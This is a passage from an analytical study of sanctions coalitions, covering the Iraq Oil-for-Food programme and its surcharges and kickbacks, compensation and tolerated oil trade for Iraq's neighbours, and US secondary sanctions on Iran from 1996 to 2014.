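Washington and London responded in 2001 with a plan for "smart sanctions", which would free most civilian trade and tighten control over military goods and smuggled oil, but they withdrew it in July. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, attributes the withdrawal to Russian, Chinese and French opposition in *Regime Finance and Procurement* (2004), although only Russia had threatened a veto. In May 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed a similar plan as Resolution 1409. Contracts for goods on a list of items with possible military uses still needed review, while other civilian goods no longer needed the committee's approval. The five permanent members could agree again once the controls covered only goods that all of them still wanted to deny Iraq.

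### How the Oil-for-Food Programme worked

By then most of Iraq's trade ran through an exception to the embargo. The Council created the Oil-for-Food Programme in April 1995 because evidence of hunger and disease in Iraq was weakening support for the sanctions. Saddam Hussein had rejected earlier versions for years, and oil exports under the programme began only in December 1996. The programme ran in phases of about six months.

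In each phase Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization chose its buyers and signed contracts with them. UN overseers checked that the price was fair, and the buyer paid into a UN account at a French bank, BNP. The UN deducted its own costs and 30 percent (25 percent from late 2000) to compensate victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Iraq could spend most of the rest on food, medicine and other approved goods from suppliers it also chose. The UN account paid those suppliers on delivery, and the rules were meant to keep the money out of the Iraqi government's hands.

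Iraq had fought hard in the negotiations for the right to choose its buyers, and it soon used that right for political ends. In the first phase the oil ministry sold to anyone who could send a ship, and the first buyer was an American. Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Iraq then allocated oil to American companies, hoping to soften Washington's attitude. When he saw no change, Iraq gave their share to Russian companies. From mid-1998 a committee under Ramadan refused direct sales to American, British and Japanese companies and favoured French, Russian and Chinese ones. Oil-for-Food therefore let Iraq counter American side payments by rewarding, under UN supervision, states that were moving away from enforcement.

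The Russian government helped distribute Iraq's oil allocations. Its energy ministry sent Baghdad lists of how much oil each Russian company should get, and when the oil company Tatneft asked Iraq for more in 1999, Iraq refused because the ministry had allocated Tatneft nothing. Russian officials told the inquiry that the ministry had nominated companies but denied that it had divided up the oil. French officials also defended their country's commercial interests. In October 1998 one of them complained to an Iraqi official in Paris that British and American firms were using offices in France to obtain contracts meant for French companies. Ramadan ordered Iraq's ministries to check where companies were registered.

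Iraq also gave allocations, or vouchers, to individuals and parties that opposed the sanctions. A politician with no tanker or refinery could pass the allocation to an oil trader and keep a margin, which the Iraq Survey Group puts at 10 to 35 cents a barrel. At 25 cents, two million barrels would yield $500,000. Iraqi records show that the Communist Party of the Russian Federation was allocated 125.1 million barrels, of which companies collected 106.9 million. Jean-Bernard Mérimée, France's ambassador to the UN from 1991 to 1995, received $165,725 from the sale of oil that Iraq allocated to him in 2001, when he was a special adviser to Annan.

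### Lawful contracts and illicit payments

A company that bought oil at the approved price and paid the UN account broke no rule, even if Iraq had chosen it because of how the company's home government voted. Hidden resale was legally more doubtful, because the standard contract forbade resale without approval. Secret payments to the Iraqi government were plainly illegal, and Iraq collected two kinds.

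Oil buyers paid Iraq surcharges from the autumn of 2000. The UN price usually left them enough profit to pay an extra 10 cents a barrel. Iraq then tried to charge 50 cents, but most of its regular customers refused, and it settled for 25 to 30 cents. Buyers paid into Iraqi accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or took cash to Iraqi embassies, mainly the one in Moscow. The sanctions committee had to agree on oil prices, and a year later the United States and Britain began withholding their agreement until tankers had loaded, to stop the surcharges. The price could then match the market, which removed the margin that had paid for the surcharge. Demand for Iraqi oil fell, and Iraq abandoned the surcharge in the autumn of 2002.

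Companies that sold goods to Iraq paid it kickbacks. Iraq began in 1999 by charging inflated fees for inland transport, and in 2000 it added a general charge of about 10 percent, often called "after-sales service". For example, a supplier of goods worth $1 million would write a contract for $1.1 million, pay Iraq $100,000 before delivery, and recover the $100,000 from the UN account. This let Iraq take money out of UN control and spend it on anything.

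| Flow, 1996–2003 | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All oil sales, to 248 companies | $64.2 billion | Lawful when paid to the UN account |
| Oil sales to Russian companies | $19.3 billion (30%) | Same |
| Oil sales to Chinese companies, including a London subsidiary | $4.9 billion (8%) | Same |
| Oil sales to French companies | $4.4 billion (7%) | Same |
| Goods sold to Iraq, by 3,614 companies | $34.5 billion | Lawful, apart from hidden kickbacks |
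| Oil surcharges | $229 million | Illicit |
| Transport fees | $530 million | Illicit |
| After-sales-service fees | $1.02 billion | Illicit |

The Iraq Survey Group gives different shares, with 30 percent for Russia, 15 percent for France and 10 percent for China. It counted allocations by the nationality of the person or company Iraq meant to reward, while the Volcker figures in the table count purchases by the nationality of the company that signed the contract. Some French beneficiaries passed their oil to companies registered elsewhere, which probably explains part of the difference for France.

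Surcharges and kickbacks came to $1.8 billion, less than 3 percent of the value of the oil sold. Iraq earned far more by selling oil outside the programme, much of it to Jordan, Turkey and Syria. The Volcker committee, in its statement on ReliefWeb, estimated these outside sales at $10.99 billion. The Iraq Survey Group's estimate of $10.9 billion is almost the same number, but it covers all illicit income, both inside and outside the programme.

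Companies from countries that supported the sanctions paid kickbacks too. The inquiry linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 suppliers, including large firms from Australia, Britain, Germany and Sweden, though some denied paying or blamed their agents. American companies financed and bought a good deal of the oil that Iraq sold under Russian contracts. These payments show that firms were undermining the sanctions, but they reveal little about whether a government had changed its policy.

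### Did trade move the votes?

Iraq's leaders hoped that commercial interests would turn Russia, France and China against the sanctions. Their own testimony and oil ministry records, which a US Senate subcommittee published in its *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005), show that they steered oil towards these countries because they believed that all three supported lifting the sanctions. By 1999 Iraq had also signed agreements with major French, Russian and Chinese companies to develop its fields once sanctions ended, but none with British or Dutch ones, as Clawson points out. According to *Regime Finance and Procurement*, a government that displeased Iraq also risked never recovering the debts Iraq owed it.

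The dates suggest that Iraq's oil allocations were not what led France, Russia and China to dissent. Iraq sold no oil under the programme until December 1996 and started to favour friendly countries in mid-1997, more than three years after the three had begun to dissent. Mérimée received his oil six years after he left the Council. If trade influenced the early dissent, it did so through the prospect of oil fields and repaid debts, which fits the dates.

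Iraq's rewards also had less effect than they would have had if votes were for sale. Its allocations to American companies did not change US policy. A former Iraqi official told the Volcker inquiry that beneficiaries did not have to do a specific favour in return, and that expressing support for Iraq was often enough. Iraq seems to have been rewarding existing supporters more than winning new ones, although the rewards may have made those supporters more vocal.

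Resolution 1409 is a better test, because by 2002 the three countries' commercial positions had diverged. France's two main buyers had stopped contracting directly with Iraq when the surcharges began, and French purchases had collapsed. Russia was still the largest customer. Iraq had indirectly threatened to end trade with China if Beijing accepted a list of controlled goods. All three still voted for the list. The test is imperfect because the resolution also promised exporters easier civilian trade, but China would probably not have voted for it if Iraq had controlled Chinese policy.

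Other explanations fit particular moments better. Some of the sharpest breaks came just after air strikes, in September 1996 and December 1998, and Chirac called for an end to the oil embargo within a day of the second campaign. The misuse of UNSCOM for intelligence explains why so many governments wanted a different inspection body, but it cannot explain the wish to lift the oil embargo, because that wish was already several years old when the misuse became public.

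American statements about Saddam Hussein probably did lasting damage. From 1997 American officials publicly linked an end to the sanctions with a change of regime, which no Council resolution had demanded. If disarmament would not end the sanctions, Iraq had less reason to disarm, and a partner that kept enforcing them achieved less by doing so. In the condition for staying in a coalition, this lowers Δp. A government with no contracts at all could have lost patience for this reason. (Russian and French officials could also use it as a respectable reason for a policy that suited their companies.)

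Public concern about Iraqi civilians was spreading in countries that had little trade to gain. Denis Halliday and Hans von Sponeck, successive heads of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, resigned in protest at the effect of the sanctions. By late 1998 Brazil and Kenya were moving towards the French and Russian position. *U.S. More Isolated in U.N. on Keeping the Iraq Sanctions* (Crossette, 1999) names Malaysia and Namibia as new Council members that strengthened the opposition. Neither is a clear example of a country without a commercial interest, because the Iraq Survey Group lists an oil allocation of seven million barrels for Namibia's government and a much larger one for a Malaysian company.

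Records of how the governments reached their decisions would be stronger evidence than any of this. They would suggest a bought vote if a foreign ministry changed its voting instructions soon after a contract, against the advice of its own weapons experts, and sincere disagreement if its private assessment of Iraq's weapons matched what it said in public. Iraqi files show only what Iraq wanted, and the Survey Group cautions that many of them do not reveal whether a foreign official agreed to anything. Russia told the Volcker inquiry that it could not identify any relevant energy ministry staff or records. There is slight evidence that China was sincere, since the Survey Group judges that Beijing publicly called for an end to the sanctions while privately advising Iraq to cooperate more with the UN.

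On this evidence, commercial interests gave Russia and France an early reason to want the embargo lifted, and probably made them more persistent. But those interests do not explain why opposition was so broad by 1999. American policy had given many other governments their own reasons to object, and their opposition made it easier for Russia and France to present their position as the majority's.

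### Did the sanctions work?

After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons and no active programmes to make them. George Lopez and David Cortright, two American scholars of sanctions, concluded in *Containing Iraq* (2004) that the sanctions had worked. They argued that the embargo had pushed Iraq into accepting inspections, deprived it of the money to rebuild its army, and kept out materials it needed for weapons. By this account, the coalition achieved its main aim even while its members quarrelled.

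The Iraq Survey Group found that national income per head fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, and that inspections and a shortage of money severely hindered Iraq's arms purchases. The Oil-for-Food Programme kept most of Iraq's oil revenue under UN control even after the coalition had split.

Critics reply that containment was failing by 2001. The Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports* summarises the Survey Group's view that Iraq had nearly escaped the trade restrictions in practice by the end of 1999. The budget of the agency that bought much of Iraq's military equipment grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. Saddam Hussein predicted in January 2000 that the embargo "will corrode by itself", without a Council resolution. Iraq was importing conventional arms, as well as goods that could have served a weapons programme, and nobody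 was inspecting its factories.

The critics also credit inspections and war with disarming Iraq. UNSCOM destroyed most of Iraq's weapons and production sites in the 1990s, Iraq secretly destroyed others itself, and it readmitted inspectors in 2002 while the United States was threatening to invade. But the effects of inspections and sanctions are hard to separate, because Iraq tolerated UNSCOM largely in the hope of ending the embargo. Better evidence comes from the period between December 1998 and November 2002, when Iraq had no inspectors to fear and a growing illicit income but did not restart production. Sanctions may have been the reason, either because they kept out key equipment or because Saddam Hussein was waiting for them to end first, but fear of further American bombing would have had the same effect.

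The two sides are partly answering different questions. Iraq's lack of weapons of mass destruction in 2003 shows the constraints had held until then, while the growth in illicit trade suggests they would have weakened. Resolution 1409 complicates the second point, because it reunited the Council around narrower controls that France, Russia and China had less to lose by enforcing. The invasion began only ten months after those controls were adopted, too soon to show whether the three governments would have enforced them.

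## Iraq's neighbours: compensation, tolerated trade and smuggling

The largest gap in the embargo on Iraq was the oil it sold to its neighbours outside the Oil-for-Food Programme. Much of this trade was open, and the governments leading the embargo mostly let it continue. They had first used money to try to keep the neighbours in the coalition.

### The right to consult

Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state with "special economic problems" caused by sanctions only the right to consult the Security Council. Article 49 requires members to join in "mutual assistance" in carrying out the measures but does not specify who pays or how much.

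The Council had some experience of this from its sanctions on Southern Rhodesia. *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council* (1993), a report by the UN Secretary-General, reviews that experience. In 1967 Portugal asked for compensation for Mozambique, then its colony, and the Council took no action. In 1973, however, the Council sent a mission to Zambia to assess what the country needed to reroute its trade, and donors covered that year's capital costs in full. In later resolutions, the UN still complained that the aid was too small. *The Role of Article 50 of the UN Charter in the Search* (Carver and Hulsmann, 2000) cites a legal commentary that says the UN's special accounts for Zambia, Mozambique and Botswana were always short of money.

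Jordan invoked Article 50 within two weeks of the embargo on Iraq. By March 1991, 21 states had done so, including India, Poland, the Philippines and Uruguay, and they put their combined losses at more than $30 billion. The Council had never received so many requests, and it passed them to the sanctions committee, which set up a working group. The group had few resources and little specialist expertise, so it relied largely on what the applicants told it. In its standard recommendation, the group recognised the country's need, appealed to all states for help, and invited bodies such as the World Bank to review their programmes there.

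On 22 March 1991 the 21 states jointly wrote to the Council that these appeals had "not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs". The Council responded with another "solemn appeal". The claimants had an incentive to estimate high, so $30 billion is best treated as an upper estimate. But even if the true figure was half that, the committee had no money to give them.

### Where the money went

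The United States raised the money outside the UN. The Los Angeles Times article *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo* reported that the administration of President George H. W. Bush feared the embargo would fail without significant aid to the frontline states of Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. In September 1990 the administration set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group. The US Treasury chaired and staffed the group, which had no connection with the UN, according to a British minister's written answer in Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. By January 1991 donors had pledged $13.4 billion, including $8.8 billion from the Gulf monarchies and $2 billion from Japan. Of the total, $10.5 billion was for the three frontline states.

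Egypt and Turkey, two of the three main beneficiaries, received their aid without invoking Article 50 of the UN Charter. Most of the 21 countries that had invoked it shared the remaining aid. An internal World Bank note from 1990 said that funding for the three "seems adequate" and expressed concern that the bank would appear interested only in them.

Donors were also slow to pay what they had pledged. Frank Conahan of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, testified that by May 1991 they had paid $8.9 billion of the $16.1 billion pledged (*Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, 1991). By October, according to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991), they had paid $10.6 billion of $16.2 billion, or 65 percent. Allied governments had by then paid 94 percent of the $54 billion they had promised the United States for the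 war itself. The UN's count of aid paid to the affected countries is lower, at $8.3 billion for 1990 and 1991.

Egypt, which had also sent troops to the Gulf, received especially generous aid and debt relief. According to MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991), Saudi Arabia gave it $1.5 billion in loans and grants and joined Kuwait in cancelling $6.6 billion of its debts. The United States forgave about $7 billion more. MERIP notes that Egypt would never have repaid some of the Arab debt anyway. Nobody can say how much of this help was compensation for the embargo, because the donors were also rewarding military support.

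### Jordan's losses and Jordan's aid

Jordan's case is the best documented. In 1989 Iraq bought more than a fifth of Jordan's exports and supplied 80 percent of its energy. In October 1990 a former UN official, Jean Ripert, spent five days in Amman working through the figures with the Jordanian government. Pérez de Cuéllar (1990), in *Carta de fecha 22 de octubre de 1990 dirigida por el Secretario*, sent the results to the Council as Secretary-General. They give these estimates, in millions of dollars:

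| Loss | August–December 1990 | Each month of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | 229 | 63 |
| Transport, including goods in transit to Iraq | 103 | 28 |
| Workers' remittances | 122 | 26 |
| Travel and tourism | 274 | 41 |
| Total from the embargo, if Jordan kept buying Iraqi oil | 728 | 158 |
| Extra cost of replacing Iraqi oil | 225–248 | 33–52 |
| Other losses from the crisis, such as cancelled Gulf grants | 568 | 93 |

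By the end of 1991 the embargo would have cost Jordan $728 million plus twelve times $158 million, or about $2.6 billion. The Secretary-General's 1993 report puts the aid Jordan received through the coordination group at about $1.3 billion for 1990 to 1992. Aid covered about half of the estimated loss, even though the aid figure also includes 1992. If Jordan had also stopped buying Iraqi oil, the loss would have been $3.2–3.5 billion and the aid would have covered about 40 percent.

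Both the loss and the aid figures can be disputed. Ripert counted the whole collapse in tourism as a cost of the embargo because he could not separate it from the effect of people's fear of war. Without tourism, the loss to the end of 1991 falls to about $1.9 billion, and aid covers 70 percent of it. Jordan also received $1.2 billion in debt relief in 1992. Counted as compensation, this would nearly close the gap between aid and the full loss, including tourism, but relief on old debts brings in no new money to replace lost exports. The embargo was then in its second year and lasted more than a decade longer.

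Ripert found no doubts in Amman that the government intended to enforce the embargo, but he did hear fears that ordinary Jordanians would ignore it for profit or out of political sympathy for Iraq. Truck traffic towards the Iraqi border was already increasing. He concluded that other countries had to pay Jordan compensation, not just promise it.

### From cash to exceptions

The oil was the hardest part for Jordan to give up. Iraq was delivering 41,000 barrels a day at $16.40 a barrel, far below the market price that autumn, and had offered more for free. Jordan paid no cash for the deliveries, because Iraq was using them to repay a debt. A pipeline from Saudi Arabia to Jordan's only refinery was carrying no oil, and trade between the two countries had nearly stopped as relations worsened.

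The sanctions committee took note of Jordan's purchases and did not stop them. Carver and Hulsmann call this a de facto exemption. A Jordanian official described it as approval and said that imports had returned to their pre-war level on 1 June 1991, according to MEES's *Jordan's Crude Oil Imports from Iraq Rise to 55,000 b/d* (1991), an article in an oil industry newsletter. Jordan and Iraq had traded oil under annual agreements, or protocols, since at least 1983. They continued to negotiate the terms every year throughout the sanctions, as the Iraq Survey Group's *Translations of Iraq's Bilateral Trade Protocols* shows.

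Turkey's trade with Iraq developed around truck traffic across their border. In August 1996 Turkey asked the sanctions committee to let it import Iraqi oil for its own use, citing the damage the embargo had done to its economy. It later signed a trade protocol with Iraq. Syria followed with its own in 2000, and the pipeline from Iraq to the Syrian coast reopened around the end of that year. The House Committee on International Relations (2005) heard evidence that more than $1.8 billion in oil proceeds passed through the Commercial Bank of Syria between June 2000 and February 2003, into accounts that Iraq's oil marketing agency controlled. Egypt's protocol came last and earned Iraq only about $33 million, in late 2001 and early 2002.

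The figures below come from the Iraq Survey Group's final report, often called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. The report's totals for Jordan and for all the protocols come from the Los Angeles Times, and the income from abuse of Oil-for-Food comes directly from the Iraq Survey Group. The second and fourth amounts are calculated by subtraction.

| Source of Iraq's illicit income, 1990–2003 | Billions of dollars |
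|---|---|
| Protocol with Jordan | 4.4 |
| Protocols with Turkey, Syria and Egypt | 3.6 |
| Abuse of Oil-for-Food, mainly surcharges and kickbacks | 1.7 |
| Everything else, including private smuggling | 1.2 |
| Total | 10.9 |

Iraq earned more than two and a half times as much from its trade with Jordan alone as from abusing the UN programme, though the abuse later caused the greater scandal. The earnings from Jordan are about what the known deliveries would have produced. At 55,000 barrels a day and $16.40 a barrel, Jordan would have bought oil worth $330 million a year, or roughly $4 billion over twelve years.

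Very little of this trade was secret. A report by the Coalition for International Justice, an advocacy group, said that any observer at the Turkish and Jordanian borders could see its extent (summarised in MEED's *Financing a weapons programme*). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2005) concluded that the United States and other UN members had acquiesced in it. Under US law, countries that broke the embargo could lose US aid, but successive administrations waived this penalty every year for Jordan and Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*.

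### What an exception costs

Washington had reasons to tolerate the trade. American and British planes patrolled northern Iraq from Turkish bases, and Jordan had a moderate government that could talk to both sides. Losing either country's cooperation would probably have hurt the campaign more than the oil trade did. The protocols earned Iraq $8 billion, about one eighth as much as the $64.2 billion in oil it sold under UN supervision. The exception for Jordan also looked fairly harmless in 1990, when the oil went toward reducing Iraq's debts and Iraq received no cash.

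Iraq's trade with its neighbours became more harmful over time. Iraq went on to receive trade credits from Jordan, goods and services from Turkey, and arms shipped through Syria. The Iraq Survey Group links the growth in Iraq's income to expensive procurement programmes.

An exception to sanctions is a kind of side payment, but the target provides the benefit, as Iraq did when it sold Jordan oil at a discount. A government that depends on such oil has to stay on good terms with the target, rather than with donors as it would if it depended on aid. It also loses the discount if the sanctions succeed in cutting off the target's exports. Exceptions are still tempting because they don't require a budget vote. The United States later granted them to some buyers of Iranian oil.

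Exceptions also encourage further requests. Romania asked to import Iraqi oil on the same terms as Jordan, and the committee refused. Carver and Hulsmann find the reason for the different treatment unclear. Jordan depended on Iraq much more, but the committee had no published rule on how dependent a country had to be to qualify. Turkey's request followed in 1996 and Syria's protocol in 2000. This sequence is consistent with each exception making the next one harder to refuse, but it doesn't prove it, because by 2000 the Council was divided for other reasons and Syria may not have needed a precedent.

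Donors could have tried to end Jordan's oil trade with Iraq by paying for replacement oil. On Ripert's figures, this would have cost $0.6–0.9 billion up to the end of 1991, and probably less in practice, since he assumed a 1991 oil price of at least $25 a barrel and the actual price was lower. That is a small part of the $16 billion that donors pledged, and Saudi Arabia could have supplied the oil by pipeline. But somebody would have had to renew the arrangement every year until 2003, and most of Jordan's budget support arrived in 1991, when the crisis was still new.

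### The states around Yugoslavia

The Council imposed a trade embargo on Serbia and Montenegro, then called the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, in May 1992. Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine asked for help under Article 50. So did Uganda, where a Yugoslav firm had been building an important road. The committee used the method it had developed for Iraq and issued the same kind of appeal.

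Eleven states had replied by November 1993. Antigua and Barbuda, Ecuador, Malawi and Nigeria said they could not afford to contribute, and Ecuador, Hungary and Turkey described their own losses. Carver and Hulsmann count seven replies to later requests for information in 1995, six in 1996, five in 1997 and one, from Germany, in 1999. Few states replied even at the start, though the number of replies is a poor measure of the money given, and interest was bound to fall once the sanctions had ended. The early response was most likely weak because these countries had no equivalent of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, rich governments with an immediate stake in the embargo. Here too the committee granted limited exceptions to states that asked for them.

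### Why there is no standing fund

In *An Agenda for Peace*, his 1992 plan for strengthening the UN, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Security Council to find ways to protect third countries from the cost of sanctions. He argued that this was fair and would encourage them to cooperate. Several governments went further and proposed a permanent fund that would start paying as soon as the Council imposed sanctions. It would cover lost trade, lost remittances, higher energy costs and the claims of private companies. One version would have charged members according to the scale for peacekeeping costs, on which the Council's permanent members pay extra. Others would have relied on voluntary contributions or savings in the UN budget.

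The United Nations report of 1993 sets out the objections. If the Council had to find the money before it could act, it might be unable to impose sanctions and have only force as an alternative. States are legally bound to comply with the Council, and the Charter does not provide for paying them to do so. Opponents also thought a fund would be too small for the problem and would duplicate the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

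The last objection is the weakest. The IMF offered to lend to countries in difficulty, but loans have to be repaid, so they only postpone the loss. The Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development replied that their founding agreements did not let them protect states directly from the effects of sanctions. Boutros-Ghali found that much of the aid for the 21 states in the Iraq case came from existing programmes rather than new money. The objection about paralysis is more serious, though it applies mainly to a fund that must pay every claim in full. A fund with a fixed budget and an independent assessor would not have delayed the Council, but it would have left large losses uncovered.

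Boutros-Ghali proposed a compromise: the UN Secretariat would study the likely damage to neighbours before the Council voted, all claimants would use one method of calculating losses, and a group of donors would meet to consider a joint appeal. He left the creation of a fund to be decided case by case. A UN expert group produced a method for calculating losses in 1998. When the Secretary-General asked all members for their views on it, five replied (Belarus, Poland, Russia, Slovakia and Ukraine), none of them a large aid donor.

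In October 1999 China told a UN committee that developing countries still wanted a trust fund and a permanent way to consult (United Nations, 1999). India argued in the same debate that the Charter was never meant to leave these countries' losses from sanctions unaddressed. The countries that would have paid had little to gain from agreeing, because a standing fund would have obliged them to compensate Uruguay and Bangladesh on the same terms as Turkey. The 1990 arrangement had let them choose whom to pay.

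## Iran, 1996–2023: US penalties on foreign firms in place of agreement

The United States had raised billions of dollars to keep Egypt, Turkey and Jordan in the coalition against Iraq. Against Iran, it relied more on threatening to penalize foreign companies, which it tried three times between 1996 and 2023. European governments opposed the first and third attempts and supported the second, so comparing them gives some idea of what such threats can achieve without agreement.

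### A choice between two markets

Secondary sanctions work mainly through the dollar. Suppose a Korean refinery pays for its oil in dollars. Its bank normally sends the money through a correspondent account, which it holds at an American bank. The US government cannot order the Korean bank to do anything, but it can order the American bank to close the account. The Korean bank would then struggle to serve any customer who trades in dollars, including those with no business in Iran. As the political scientist Eric Lorber described it in a 2014 reply to Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, foreign companies could do business in US financial markets or in Iran, but not in both.

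Secondary sanctions raise the expected loss from penalties, *F* in the condition for staying in a coalition. They also shift the decision from governments, which weigh the security benefit of stopping an Iranian bomb, to companies, which mostly compare *F* with *G*, their profit from the trade.

Suppose a bank earns $20 million a year in Iran and $2 billion a year from business that requires dollars. It would do better to leave Iran if it thinks the chance of losing its access to dollars that year is more than 1 percent. A few well-publicised penalties can convince it that the risk is that high. A small trading house that earns $20 million from Iran and $5 million from American business would stay even if it were certain to lose the American business. The threat of US penalties is therefore strongest against large international firms and weakest against firms with little American or dollar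 business to lose.

### The 1996 act and the South Pars waiver

President Bill Clinton banned American trade with and investment in Iran in 1995, but US allies refused to follow. That November, Iran invited foreign companies to develop its oil and gas fields for the first time since the 1979 revolution. Congress responded with the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of August 1996.

According to Katzman's *The Iran-Libya Sanctions Act (ILSA)* (2005), the act required the president to choose at least two of six penalties for any foreign company that invested more than $20 million in Iran's energy sector in one year. The penalties included losing US export credits, large loans from US banks, US government contracts and the right to sell goods in the United States. The act did not penalize buying Iranian oil. Congress had first considered penalizing foreign sales of energy equipment, but the Clinton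 administration thought such sales would be too hard to monitor.

The European Union regarded the act as an attempt to apply American law to European companies. It threatened to bring a case at the World Trade Organization, and in November 1996 it adopted a "blocking statute", *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*. Article 5 forbids European companies to comply with the American laws that the statute lists. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the statute also cancels the effect in the EU of foreign court rulings based on those laws and lets companies sue to recover their losses. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying the American laws can ask the Commission for permission to comply.

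The first test came in September 1997, when Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia signed a $2 billion contract to develop part of South Pars, an offshore gas field. Clinton wrote to the French and Russian presidents, without success. His officials then studied whether penalties would stop the project and concluded that they would not, as one of them explained in the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Background Officials* (1998). Total had sold almost all of its American assets before it announced the deal. Gazprom had given up a $750 million credit line from a US government bank, which was Washington's only leverage over it. Petronas had no significant American business.

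On 18 May 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright found that the project fell under the act but waived the penalties. According to the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State Iran and Libya Sanctions Act (ILSA)*, penalties would probably have led to retaliation against American firms. They would also have put at risk European help in isolating Iraq and managing the crises in Kosovo and Bosnia, as well as Russia's ratification of a nuclear arms treaty. These risks support Drezner's doubts about punishing members that have already left a coalition.

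In return, the EU promised tighter controls on exports that could help Iran's weapons programmes and closer cooperation against terrorism. Albright indicated that European companies could expect similar waivers for similar projects. The United States had in effect traded a weak threat against oil investment for European agreement to controls more directly related to weapons. Thirteen senators had urged Clinton to go ahead with the penalties, warning in a letter that a waiver would "reveal the United States as a paper tiger" (Acronym Institute, 1998).

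Drezner nevertheless wrote in 2000, citing Clawson's 1998 work, that the act had helped deny Iran any appreciable foreign capital. Later contracts make this hard to accept for the years after the waiver. Katzman lists eleven with published values between February 1999 and February 2004, worth about $13.5 billion in total, for companies including Shell, Total, Italy's ENI and Norway's Statoil. That total excludes larger agreements with Chinese and Indian firms. One of the eleven contracts was for the Balal oil field. American officials had claimed some credit when an Indonesian company, Bakrie, dropped out of that project, although the Asian financial crisis had also hurt the company. Total, ENI and a Canadian company took on the project within a year of the waiver.

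The totals overstate what Iran received, because they estimate spending over the whole life of each project and work on some had not begun. GAO's *Iran Sanctions* (2007) gives the same caution about the roughly $20 billion in energy contracts that Iran signed from 2003. Drezner's claim is more plausible for 1996 and 1997, when companies did not yet know whether the United States would enforce the act. Katzman reports a similar view, that the act slowed Iran's energy development until foreign companies began to realise they would not be penalised. By April 2005 the United States had penalised no firms under the act.

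### UN cover and American banking laws, 2006–2015

The second attempt had far more support. The Security Council passed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006 and extended them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The early resolutions barred the supply of certain nuclear materials and technology, froze the assets of people and companies linked to the nuclear and missile programmes, and banned purchases of Iranian arms. None of the resolutions banned purchases of Iranian oil, but they established that Iran's nuclear programme was an international problem, and other governments used them as a basis for stricter sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2022), the main source for what follows, dates the change in European policy to the 2010 resolution. The EU had been negotiating a trade agreement with Iran as recently as 2005, but after the resolution it adopted sanctions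 nearly as broad as the American ones.

From 2006, US Treasury officials briefed foreign bankers on how Iran used the financial system to pay for weapons technology and armed groups, and persuaded at least 80 banks to stop handling transactions with Iranian banks. From November 2008 the Treasury also barred foreign banks from obtaining dollars in the United States for any deal involving Iran.

Prosecutors gave bankers another reason to listen. Penalties for secretly moving Iranian money through New York frightened foreign banks much as secondary sanctions did, though they were not strictly secondary sanctions, because the banks had broken US law on US soil. Credit Suisse paid $536 million in 2009 and ING paid $619 million in 2012. HSBC also agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion in 2012, according to GAO, and BNP Paribas forfeited about $9 billion in 2014. Several of these cases also involved other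 countries under US sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan.

Congress added two laws that threatened banks directly. The first, the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010, required the Treasury to close the American accounts of any foreign bank that did significant business with Iranian entities on certain sanctions lists. It also penalised companies that sold Iran gasoline, set a 180-day deadline for deciding whether a firm had broken the 1996 act, and spared firms that promised to leave Iran. In July 2012 the Treasury used the new power against two banks, China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. Elaf cut its Iranian business, and the Treasury lifted its penalty in May 2013.

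The second law was a section of the defence authorisation act for 2012, which took effect on the last day of 2011. It targeted the oil trade by threatening to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which received the payments for Iranian oil. Without exceptions, the law would have required the United States to cut off the main banks of Japan, India and China, so it exempted the banks of any country that had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. Each exemption lasted 180 days, and a country had to cut its purchases again to renew it. The sanctions applied only while the president found that the world had enough oil from other suppliers.

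Congress did not define a "significant reduction," though several senators proposed a cut of 18 percent in the amount paid. Three such cuts in a row would leave a buyer with about 55 percent of its original purchases. Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey came close to that, although their figures measure barrels rather than money. Each was still buying between 57 and 60 percent of its 2011 volume when an interim nuclear agreement froze the cuts in January 2014. China was still buying 75 percent and kept its exception, so Washington evidently did not hold every buyer to the same standard. In all, 20 countries and territories qualified for exceptions.

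| Iranian crude oil sales, thousands of barrels a day | 2011 | 2014–2016 average | May 2018 | December 2021 (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600 | negligible | over 520 | 0 |
| China | 550 | 410 | 700 | 600 |
| Japan | 325 | 190 | 133 | 0 |
| India | 320 | 190 | 620 | 0 |
| South Korea | 230 | 130 | 100 | 0 |
| Turkey | 200 | 120 | 200 | unknown |
| All buyers | 2,500 | 1,060 | 2,450 | 1,100 |

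The exceptions resembled the tolerated oil trade between Iraq and Jordan but improved on it in two ways. They shrank at each renewal, and from February 2013 another American law restricted how Iran could use the money. Buyers had to pay into an account in their own country, and Iran could spend the balance only on that country's goods. Payments from Indian refiners, for example, could buy only Indian products. This reduced Iran's access to cash. It also gave the buying countries a side payment, at no cost to the United States, because Iran had to spend the money with their exporters.

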